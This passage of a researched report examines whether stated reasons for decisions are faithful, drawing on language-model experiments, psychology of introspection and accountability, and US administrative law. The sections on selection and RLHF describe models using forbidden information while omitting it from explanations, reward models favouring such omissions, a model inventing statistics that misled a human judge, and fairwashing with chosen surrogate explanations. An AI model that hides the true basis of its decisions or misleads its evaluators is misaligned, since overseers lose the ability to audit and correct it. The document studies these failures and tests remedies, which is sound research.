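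Randomness can seriously distort a single comparison but matters less across thousands. It can produce hundreds of flips in the religion test, but it would rarely split them 224 to 131. Sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model rewrite the altered résumés three times for nine factors, and every effect kept its direction, which random sensitivity to details like commas would not produce. In that test, however, a stated willingness to relocate raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate by 2.2 to 3.1 points, at least as much as race or gender did, so effects of that size are evidently easy to produce.

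The concern about model-written inputs is the strongest. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate factors because the altered versions changed more than they should have, but some flawed pairs seem to remain. One published example is meant to isolate the effect of formal writing. In the casual version, the applicant wants $73,937 to take a nice vacation and "just relax", while in the formal version, the money will allow "my family and me to recharge". Gemma 3 27B rejected the first and approved the second, but the difference could be due to the tone or to the mention of family. The janitor's application is a cleaner test because only the word for his ethnicity changed.

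## What happens when explanations are chosen for approval

In the experiments described so far, models left out factors that had influenced their answers, even though nobody was choosing among their explanations. If a developer or organization chooses responses based on how they read, the stated reasons could become even less faithful.

The invented lender's twenty refusal letters were a mild case. The scoring model had refused the loan before the language model wrote the letters, so choosing among them could affect only the stated reasons. When each candidate response contains both a decision and its reasons, choosing among them can also change which factors the decisions depend on.

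### The argument and its premises

A *barred factor* is a feature of the case that the rules forbid a model to use. The argument that selection favours hiding such a factor has three premises:

1. The evaluator sees only the text of a response.
2. The evaluator rewards good outcomes and penalizes a response that admits using the barred factor.
3. Using the barred factor improves outcomes.

A response that ignores the factor misses the better outcome, while one that uses the factor and admits it gets the better outcome but is penalised. A response that uses the factor without mentioning it gets the better outcome and avoids the penalty, because the evaluator cannot tell it from a response that reached the same answer by permitted means. Selection therefore favours using the factor and omitting it from the reasons. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as responses vary enough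 for some to omit the factor.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of how developers design training rewards, uses the term "faithfulness bias" for a reward model's preference for plausible explanations over faithful ones. The survey attributes this bias to the limit described in the first premise.

Each premise can be false. The evaluator may have evidence beyond the text, such as the result of a counterfactual test or the points the lender's scoring model deducted for each field. A longer explanation would not count as such evidence, because it is more text from the same source.

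An evaluator may also be unable to recognize a good outcome. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a reviewer of refusals can reward only the decisions that look right. Using a barred factor then earns approval if it brings decisions closer to what the reviewer expects, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Some reviewers might also treat an admission that the factor was used neutrally, or even give credit for candour. But where a written policy forbids the factor, a file that shows its use is not defensible, so some penalty is likely.

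Finally, the barred factor may be useless. A postcode might predict repayment only because it is correlated with income, and a model that already has the applicant's income would then gain nothing from it. Selection would not favour responses that used the postcode, and leaving it out of the reasons would be harmless.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 point if the model admits to using a barred factor. The model is right 90% of the time when it uses that factor and 70% of the time when it doesn't.

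| What the response does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Ignores the factor | 0.70 |
| Uses the factor and admits it | 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 |
| Uses the factor and omits it | 0.90 |

Omitting the factor scores 0.20 higher than obeying the rule and one point higher than admitting the factor was used. Even if only one draft in ten uses the factor and omits it, a batch of sixteen drafts has an 81% chance of containing at least one such draft (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

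Now suppose that a check catches an omission with probability *p*, at a penalty of 1 point. Using the factor and omitting it then scores 0.90 − *p*, compared with 0.70 for obeying the rule, so obeying is the best policy once *p* exceeds 0.2. In general, the threshold is the gain in accuracy divided by the penalty, so doubling the penalty to 2 points would lower the threshold to 0.1.

False alarms raise the threshold, because they lower the score for obeying the rule. If the check also wrongly flags a share *q* of the responses that ignored the factor, those responses score 0.70 − *q*, and obeying the rule scores higher than omission only when *p* − *q* exceeds 0.2. If the check catches 30% of omissions but wrongly flags 15% of compliant responses, omission still scores higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.55.

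Catching omissions also doesn't make admission worthwhile, because even if the check catches every omission, using the factor without mentioning it scores −0.10, the same as admitting its use. Admission becomes the best policy only if its penalty is smaller than both the gain in accuracy and the expected penalty for omission. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, admission scores 0.80, which is better than ignoring the factor and, once *p* exceeds 0.1, better than omission. The evaluator would then receive faithful reasons for decisions that break the rule. This could suit a lender that wants to find out whether its model uses postcodes, but it would be a poor way to stop the model from using them.

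### Two tasks with forbidden information

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested the argument on two tasks. In "Math Book", a model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. Its prompt includes a small book of three problems with worked solutions to two of them, including the one it has to answer. The prompt forbids the model to use the solutions.

In "BiasQA", the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. The sentence gives one person's occupation, such as toolmaker, and the prompt tells the model not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job. The task has no correct answer, so the researchers counted how often the model chose the stereotyped pronoun.

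They measured reliance on the forbidden information with a counterfactual test. For Math Book, they replaced the solution with one from an unrelated problem, and for BiasQA, they replaced the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". A larger language model read each explanation and judged whether it acknowledged the forbidden information. On samples of 100 responses, its judgments matched the researchers' for 95% of Math Book explanations and 79% of BiasQA explanations.

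Before testing any selection, Ferreira and colleagues checked whether a reward model penalizes responses that admit breaking a rule. They took 200 algebra problems with an instruction not to use the solutions, and had a language model write three responses to each: a wrong one, a correct one that admitted using the solutions, and a correct one without that admission. The reward model scored correct responses above wrong ones, but it marked down those that admitted using the solutions. When the researchers deleted the instruction, correct responses scored highly with or without the admission, so the penalty came from the conflict with the rule.

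Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 74.8% of the algebra problems correctly when its prompt included the forbidden solution and 56.7% when it didn't. Its explanations mentioned the solutions only 1.6% of the time.

In one problem, the model had to work out how long a man takes to finish five tablets if he takes one every 15 minutes. The answer is 60 minutes, because he takes the first tablet immediately. Without the solution in the prompt, the model multiplied five by 15 and answered 75. When the prompt included the solution, the model answered 60 and presented the point about the first tablet as its own reasoning.

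### Choosing the best of sixteen

Ferreira and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 8B write sixteen responses to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called *best-of-N* selection. This leaves the language model unchanged, so any difference comes from the selection.

| Measure | Single response | Best of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
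| Math Book: correct answers with the solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: explanations that acknowledge the solutions | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answers with the occupation removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: explanations that acknowledge a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

In Math Book, correct answers rose by 18.4 points while acknowledgment fell by one point. That drop is two or three responses out of 254, and repeated runs varied by nearly as much. It is safer to conclude that acknowledgment stayed close to zero than that selection reduced it.

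However, selection did not increase the model's measured reliance on the forbidden solutions, contrary to the simple prediction that it would. The gap between accuracy with and without the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 points to 15.0. Accuracy without the solution rose by 22.2 points, more than accuracy with it, so the reward model was evidently also selecting better mathematics.

The gap may have shrunk partly because of a ceiling. After selection, the model solved 78.6% of the problems without help, so the solution could add at most 21.4 points. It added 15.0, or about 70% of what was possible, compared with about 43% before selection. For a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, the gap widened from 11.8 points to 17.5. Math Book therefore gives mixed evidence about how selection affects reliance. It shows much more clearly that a large amount of reliance remained after selection and that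 the chosen explanations hardly ever mentioned it.

BiasQA fits the argument better on reliance but worse on acknowledgment. Reliance on the occupation almost tripled, from 7.6 points to 20.9. But acknowledgment also rose by 7 points, less than half as much as stereotyped answers did, whereas a strict penalty for admission should lower it. The acknowledgment figures are also less dependable in this task, because the model that classified the explanations tended to flag stereotypes that were not there.

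Ferreira and colleagues judged each response separately, counting its explanation as unfaithful if the answer matched the one the forbidden information pointed to, the answer changed when they removed that information, and the explanation did not acknowledge the information. The share of unfaithful explanations rose steadily as the number of candidate responses increased, in both tasks and with both reward models.

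### Training on the winners

Training a language model on a reward model's scores could build the same pressure into every later response. For each question, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They then used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

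The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations when the researchers sampled sixteen responses and went by the majority.

| Task | Before training | After training with the larger reward model | After training with the smaller reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book | 27.2% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| BiasQA | 14.1% | 25.0% | 9.8% |

The share rose in three of the four cases and fell to 9.8% in the other. With the smaller reward model, training made the stereotyped pronoun more common even when the occupation was hidden, from 47.4% of answers to 57.2%. Removing the occupation then changed fewer answers, so the test detected less reliance on it. The drop shows that the effect depends on what a particular evaluator favors, but it doesn't mean the model became less prone to stereotyped answers.

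Changes were smaller when the researchers took only the model's most likely response. For Math Book, the share rose from 24.8% to 27.2% with the larger reward model and to 25.7% with the smaller one. For BiasQA, it rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with the larger model and fell to 13.2% with the smaller one.

In one response to the tablet problem after this training, the model added up the times at which the man takes the tablets and got 150 minutes. It noted that 150 was not an option, decided to "take the final answer from given data", and chose 60. This explanation is nearly an admission, but it doesn't identify the data as the forbidden solutions, which shows that acknowledgment can be hard to classify.

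*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports a comparison that supports the same conclusion. Models rewarded only for correct answers were more likely to mention the cues that influenced them than models trained with reward models that evaluate the reasoning. The survey describes this measure as narrow because it records only whether the text mentions a cue.

### Giving the evaluator a second run

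If the problem arises because the evaluator sees only the text, giving it more evidence should help. Ferreira and colleagues tried this by running each question a second time without the forbidden information. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that it had used the solutions or relied on a stereotype. The reward model then scored the response with that sentence included. It already penalized such admissions, so it needed no further training.

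They compared two rules for adding the sentence. The simple rule added it whenever the answer changed. The stricter rule added it only if the original answer was the one that the forbidden information favoured and the new answer was not. With best-of-sixteen selection, the researchers looked at how much of the gap between answers with and without the forbidden information each rule removed:

| Rule for adding the admission | Math Book | BiasQA |
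|---|---|---|
| Whenever the answer changed | 9% | 32% |
| Only when it changed away from the favoured answer | 41% | 71% |

The stricter rule probably did better because it raised fewer false alarms. A model's answers can change from run to run by chance, and the simple rule treats every change as a violation. As in the numerical example, false alarms reduce the advantage of responses that obeyed the rule. Adding the admission to every response narrowed the gap only slightly, so the improvement depended on adding it to the right responses.

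The rate of acknowledgment in the models' own explanations barely changed. In Math Book, it was 1.8% under the stricter rule and 1.7% under ordinary selection. In BiasQA, it was 29.0% and 30.3%, respectively. This also matches the numerical example, in which a check makes it worthwhile to ignore the barred factor but not to admit using it. The selected explanations improved mainly because fewer answers depended on forbidden information.

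The repair was less consistent in training. With the larger reward model, it cut the share of unfaithful explanations in BiasQA from 25.0% to 11.7% under the stricter rule and to 7.5% under the simple one. In Math Book, the share barely changed, from 33.9% without the repair to 32.5% under the stricter rule and 35.2% under the simple one.

Ferreira and colleagues note that they tested only two controlled settings and that the method needs good counterfactual versions of each case. They knew the forbidden information in advance and could remove it cleanly. A lender would find it harder to remove every trace of ethnicity from an application, because other details, such as membership of an alumni network, can indicate it. The lender would also need a separate test for each barred factor. The repair also relies on the evaluator giving a response a lower score when the admission is added.

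Another approach changes what training rewards. *CRoS* (2026) tested how often models acknowledge that planted hints influenced their answers. Training that rewarded only correct answers lowered the rate slightly, from 20.2% to 18.8%. Training that also rewarded reasoning for having a causal effect on the answer raised it to 34.0%. According to the paper, this added reward leads the model to rely more on its written reasoning when it decides, so the text reflects more of what drove the answer. About two-thirds of the explanations still did not acknowledge the hint, but the result shows that the effect of selecting explanations depends on what the evaluator measures.

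### Approval by human readers

Like a reward model, a human reader has only a limited view of how a language model reached its answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model learns from a reward model built on people's judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this training teaches a model to give correct answers or only answers that look correct.

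The researchers studied correctness, which is easier to check than faithfulness. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one built for this task and a general one based on chatbot users' preferences. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and its reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how people tend to check code.

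The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether a response came from the model before or after training.

| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong responses that judges accepted, before training | Wrong responses that judges accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
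| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The judges made an effort, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

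These results may not show that ordinary training for approval makes a model better at defending wrong answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the training set-up. In the passage task, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not assess whether the argument was true.

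The language model was also missing most of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A model in that position could not raise its score by finding the right answer, so it could only improve its argument.

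They then gave both models the full passage and repeated the training with the general reward model. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle the longer text and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original study. The model no longer got worse at the task as its scores rose.

The missing text does not fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. They think this suggests that the original result is fragile.

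Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the information because human evaluators in real settings also work with limited information and little time. They stand by their conclusion. Chandna and colleagues object that the published paper never mentions these features and presents the training as standard practice. In their view, cutting off text so early would be a major bug in a commercial system.

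The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, the code also cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has reported a corrected version of that experiment. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that this study provides little evidence of how strong the incentive is in normal training.

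The original numbers are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what can happen when neither the writer nor the evaluator has the facts, as in some reviews. An auditor who reads refusal letters without the applications is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage. Giving that auditor the full application should make a wrong figure easier to catch.

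Checking the stated reasons against records would not make them faithful. The hypothetical lender's auditor could confirm the debt-to-income ratio from the payslips without learning anything about the postcode's role in the decision.

An explanation can make an evaluator's judgment worse. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) reports that a small automated checker sometimes rejected an answer shown without its reasoning, then accepted the same answer when the reasoning was included. A more capable checker was rarely misled.

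### Fair-looking explanations of unfair models

Selection can also be deliberate. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects ethical values when it might not. They studied explanations that use a *surrogate*, a simple model (such as a short list of rules) that imitates a complicated one. A company might show an auditor the surrogate because nobody can read the original.

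Many different surrogates can imitate the same model fairly well, so a company can choose which one to show. In one experiment, a model trained on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year gave the favourable prediction to men more often than to women, with a gap of 13 percentage points. One surrogate agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. The match was weaker on data about reoffending in Florida, where a surrogate with less than half the model's racial gap agreed with it in 74.8% of cases.

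A surrogate can agree with a model on most decisions and still hide a disparity between groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 235 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A surrogate that approves 65 more women but otherwise copies every decision has no gap. It still agrees with the model on 935 of the 1,000 applicants, and the 65 disagreements are the cases that a discrimination investigation would be about.

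An explanation of one decision can be chosen even more freely, because it has to match only that decision and can describe similar cases differently. In the census data, Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction and for whom predictions among similar people showed a noticeable gap between the sexes. For each woman, they found a surrogate that gave the same prediction as the model and showed no gap among similar people. Decision records usually explain a single outcome, so this result is more relevant to them than the figures for whole models.

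A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), covered four datasets and several kinds of model. The researchers looked for surrogates with less than half the unfairness of the models they explained. These surrogates still agreed with the models more than 92% of the time on the census data, 96% on bank marketing data, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on reoffending. The credit result is less striking because the gap between men and women in those models' predictions was only two or three points to begin with.

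Surrogates chosen without regard to fairness agreed with the models only slightly more often than surrogates chosen to look fair. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a high rate of agreement whether someone picked the surrogate because it looked fair. Testing the surrogate on new people does not help much either, since Aïvodji and colleagues found that agreement stayed about as high for people outside the group the explanation was meant to cover.

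They suggest looking at the whole range of surrogates that match a model well. If some look fair and others look unfair, showing a fair one is little evidence that the model itself is fair. If an auditor can obtain the model's actual decisions and the sex or race of the people affected, measuring the gap between groups directly is simpler.

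## People who must justify their decisions

Psychologists tested whether people can explain their own decisions long before language models existed. Their results are a more realistic standard for models than an imagined official who always knows and reports the true reason. The results are also relevant to how people behave when they expect to have to justify a decision, as anyone who signs a decision record does.

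### Plausible causes and real ones

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

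Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice usually judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would, rather than recalling how they made it. Reasons produced this way are faithful only when the plausible cause is the real one.

The same article reports an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this idea. Women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities, then estimated how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

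| Quality rated | Readers' explanations and the real effects | Readers' explanations and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers could explain their ratings of intelligence but not their other three ratings, and the outsiders gave much the same account every time. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the exception to a culture's fairly clear rules about what counts as evidence of intelligence. They expected university admissions officers to be reasonably accurate because they also learn explicit rules. A loan officer who applies a 40% debt limit could probably report its role correctly, but she would be less likely to notice the effect of having just read a much stronger application.

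The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, much as Arcuschin and colleagues searched for factors that models leave out. The results therefore do not show how often people misreport their reasons in general. Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five details. Critics who reanalysed the data also found evidence that readers had some access to their own reasoning.

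*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical argument that sceptics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This may successfully defend introspection, but an auditor needs to know the causes.

### Explaining a choice they did not make

The stocking study reveals an error in a group but not which individuals made it, because some people would have picked the right-hand pair wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect such errors in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had just rejected, then asked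 the participant to explain the choice.

The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 switched trials. Participants noticed 46 of the switches (13%) at the time. Counting every suspicion they voiced afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. They were no better at noticing switches when the two faces looked very different.

Independent raters found the explanations for switched choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Others fitted only the face the participant had originally chosen, so the explanations sometimes kept a trace of the real reason. Of the participants who noticed no switch, 84% believed they would have spotted one.

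The effect, called *choice blindness*, has appeared in several other settings. In three earlier computer-based versions, participants detected between 19% and 37% of switches. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. In *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) summarize evidence that many people miss the switch even when researchers account for attention and engagement. However, much of this work comes from one Swedish group, and people may care less about a stranger's photograph than about a decision they have signed.

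Choice blindness shows that a fluent defence of an outcome is weak evidence that the person defending it ever preferred it, which an auditor should remember when interviewing a caseworker about an old file. It does not show that people's explanations of their real choices are false.

### What people do know about their choices

More recent work suggests that people can report the reasons for their choices more accurately than earlier studies indicated. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights inferred from the choices.

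The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, where 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44, and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and who earned more for accurate answers, reached about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this comparison with observers as the test of self-knowledge, and the participants passed it.

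The task was easier than explaining a decision in a real case file. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and listed every attribute for them. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, although the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, with 35% to 47% identifying the right method, compared with 17% by chance.

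Carlson (2023) found that people reported their motives with similar accuracy, but those whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to distort how much they had wanted to help others. Decision records are open to the same distortion whenever the writer relied on a factor they should not have used.

### Criteria that move to fit the candidate

People can also make a biased decision look justified by changing how much weight they give each reason. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions. Participants whose decisions were biased by race or gender justified them by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had.

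For example, a manager choosing between an applicant with more experience and one with more education can say that experience matters most. If the applicants swapped qualifications, the same manager could say that education matters most. Each statement cites a true fact and a legitimate criterion, so someone reading only one file would find nothing wrong. Norton and colleagues argue that switching criteria in this way lets people look unbiased to themselves and to others. Claude followed the same pattern when it judged the janitor's six-figure income suspicious in one application and strong in the other.

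Uhlmann and Cohen reported a similar result in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Participants judged men and women for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. They decided that the job required the strengths that the applicant of the preferred sex happened to have, rather than crediting male and female applicants with different strengths. In a further experiment, participants committed to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared.

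That last finding comes from a single experiment, and many published effects in psychology have shrunk or vanished when other researchers repeated the work. Later experiments on reducing discrimination partly support the finding. Directing people's attention to criteria relevant to the decision often helped, but very similar interventions sometimes had different effects. Attitudes also change, so even if a repeat of the police chief study found no preference for men, people might still bend criteria towards the candidates they favour.

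Committing to criteria in advance can work only if the commitment also fixes how much each criterion counts. The invented lender's policy leaves the weights open, so an officer could follow it exactly and still be strict with one applicant and generous with the next. Fixed weights would also give an auditor a standard to check the stated reasons against.

### Accountability before and after an opinion forms

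Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to others. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will be accountable, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached their decision than which decision they reached.

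These conditions rule out easier strategies. People who know their audience's view can adopt it, and people who have already taken a position tend to put the extra effort into defending it. People who can do neither have to anticipate a range of objections, which makes them more likely to find the flaws in their own reasoning.

Lerner and Tetlock (2003) later offered a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Its harmful effects are well documented. In a review of the research, Hall (2015) cites studies that link accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

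Professionals are susceptible too. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

An audience can also hold people accountable for how they make a decision or for how it turns out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a handbook chapter by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), is about this distinction. Under *process accountability*, a loan officer answers for how she gathered and weighed the evidence, while under *outcome accountability* she answers for how many of her borrowers repay.

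People who are accountable for outcomes can cling to a failing decision in the hope of vindicating it, and making them accountable for process instead gives them less reason to do so. But an auditor usually learns about the process from the officer's own account, which she can tidy up, whereas whether a borrower repays doesn't depend on how persuasive her file is. When the outcome is soon known, as in forecasting contests, people who answer for accuracy can outperform people who answer for method. Auditors seldom find out how a rejected loan or job applicant would have done, so they have to judge those decisions mostly on process.

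### Choosing the option that is easier to defend

The need to justify a decision can also change which option people choose. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about *defensive decisions*, in which a manager believes one option is best for the organization but chooses another for self-protection. On average, managers reported that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the previous year had been defensive. According to the Max Planck Society's *Defensive decisions in public administration*, about 80% of the managers reported at least one, so those who reported any averaged about three. The survey covered only one organization, and some managers may have been reluctant to admit such decisions.

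Unlike the shoppers, a manager who makes a defensive decision knows the real reason for it. The file will usually contain the case for the second-best option and no mention of self-protection, so the organization ends up with an unfaithful record as well as a worse decision.

A counterfactual test, which changes details of a case to see whether the decision changes, could easily miss a decision-maker's fear of criticism. A loan officer might believe that an applicant with a 41% debt ratio would repay, but refuse her because nobody will question a refusal above 40%. The officer would have approved the loan at 39%, so the test would confirm that the ratio mattered. But no change to the application would reveal the officer's fear, because it is not a fact about the applicant.

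*Coping with Uncertainty* (Artinger, 2025) reports an experiment in which 315 managers responded to workplace scenarios. They made significantly more defensive choices when the scenario lacked both psychological safety (the sense that people can admit mistakes without punishment) and authentic leadership (roughly, leaders who are open and act on their stated values). Authentic leadership could make up for a lack of safety but added nothing where people already felt safe. The paper estimates that defensive decisions cost 10.8% of annual revenue, though nobody can observe what the rejected options would have earned.

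### When a demand for reasons improves the decision

Requiring people to give reasons is most useful if they learn of the requirement before they see the case and must state in advance the criteria they will use, because committing to criteria helps but committing to a conclusion does harm. The requirement also works better if they cannot guess which answer the auditor wants, the auditor knows enough to recognize a weak argument, and they can record a doubt without being punished.

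The invented lender does nearly the opposite. Its loan officer has to justify the refusal only after she has seen the score and a drafted reason, and she knows which grounds the auditors accept. Asking her for a longer explanation at that stage would give her more to defend but no reason to doubt the score.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

The human evidence suggests that people rationalize too, but it does not show whether people or models give more faithful reasons. None of the shoppers mentioned position, whereas the models in Young's experiment usually acknowledged the hint that had changed their answer. However, the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, while the models wrote their reasoning before answering. The models' hints were also explicit statements about the answer.

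Researchers can also give a model the same application thousands of times with one word changed, and the model will have no memory of the earlier versions. A loan officer would recognize the file the second time and might try to be consistent. Experiments on people therefore usually compare groups, and Johansson and colleagues needed a card trick to expose individual errors.

Accountability affects people because they care about consequences such as a reprimand or a colleague's opinion. Telling a model that an auditor will read its reasons adds a sentence to its prompt, which may change the output, but studies of people give little basis for predicting how. Training and the selection of drafts are closer to human accountability, and they favour whatever the evaluator rewards.

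Fifty loan officers have different habits and prejudices, some of which cancel out, and an applicant refused by one might succeed with another. A single scoring model treats everyone in a postcode the same way, so its errors do more damage but are also much easier to find for anyone who can run the model again.

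## Courts and the reasons given at the time

The invented lender's loan officer has to justify a refusal that the scoring model has already made. Courts face a related problem when a public body explains a decision one way at the time and another way after someone sues. US federal courts generally judge an agency (a government department or regulator) only on the reasons it gave when it acted. This rule excludes many post hoc reasons, but it does not require the original reasons to be faithful. That limit matters more now that a language model can write original reasons in minutes.

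The rule binds federal agencies. Private lenders and employers have separate duties under other laws.

### How the rule began

The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, was reviewing plans to reorganize a company that owned water and power utilities. During the review, the company's managers bought about 8% of its preferred shares, which would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock under the proposed plan. The SEC found no dishonesty but made the managers surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, reasoning that earlier court decisions barred such purchases by people in their position.

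The Supreme Court found that the earlier decisions did not do this. The SEC also defended its order on a new ground, arguing that its experience justified a strict rule because managers have so much control over a reorganization. The Court accepted that the SEC might have been able to adopt such a rule, but the SEC had not relied on one when it made the order. The Court held that the order had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

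Appeal courts will uphold a lower court's correct result even if it rests on a wrong reason, but they treat agencies more strictly. The Supreme Court explained that an appeal court can supply the right legal reason itself, but Congress had asked the SEC, not judges, to decide what protection investors needed. A judge who upheld the order on a policy that the SEC had never adopted would be making the SEC's decision for it. The rule therefore began as a way to keep courts out of an agency's work, not as a test of sincerity.

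Justice Black dissented. He thought the SEC's reasons were already clear, and that making the agency "use more words" would tell the Court nothing more about its purpose. The SEC then ruled against the managers again, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the second order in an opinion by Justice Murphy. The commissioners may have thought hard about the policy in between, or they may have had their staff write a better defence of a conclusion they never doubted, and the rule allows either.

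### From lawyers' arguments to officials' second thoughts

The Supreme Court case *Burlington Truck Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1962) arose after a union boycott led large trucking companies to refuse freight from smaller Nebraska firms. The Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal transport regulator, could have ordered the companies to carry the freight. It licensed a new competitor instead and did not explain the choice. Its lawyers later told the Court that an order would not have worked. The Court replied that the Commission had never found this, and that judges may not accept "appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations for agency action". It also faulted the Commission for not stating a rational connection between the facts it found and its choice.

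In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the federal road safety agency's decision to cancel a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had concluded that automatic seatbelts would not protect people well enough. Justice White, writing for the Court, found this explanation insufficient because doubts about seatbelts gave the agency no reason to abandon airbags, and it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, calls the opinion the famous statement of a duty that courts have applied for over a century. The duty requires an agency to study the evidence that bears on its decision and to "articulate a satisfactory explanation" for what it does.

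Under *State Farm*, an agency also acts unlawfully if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A court usually learns which factors the agency relied on from the agency's own explanation and file, even though the rule sounds like a test of what led to the decision.

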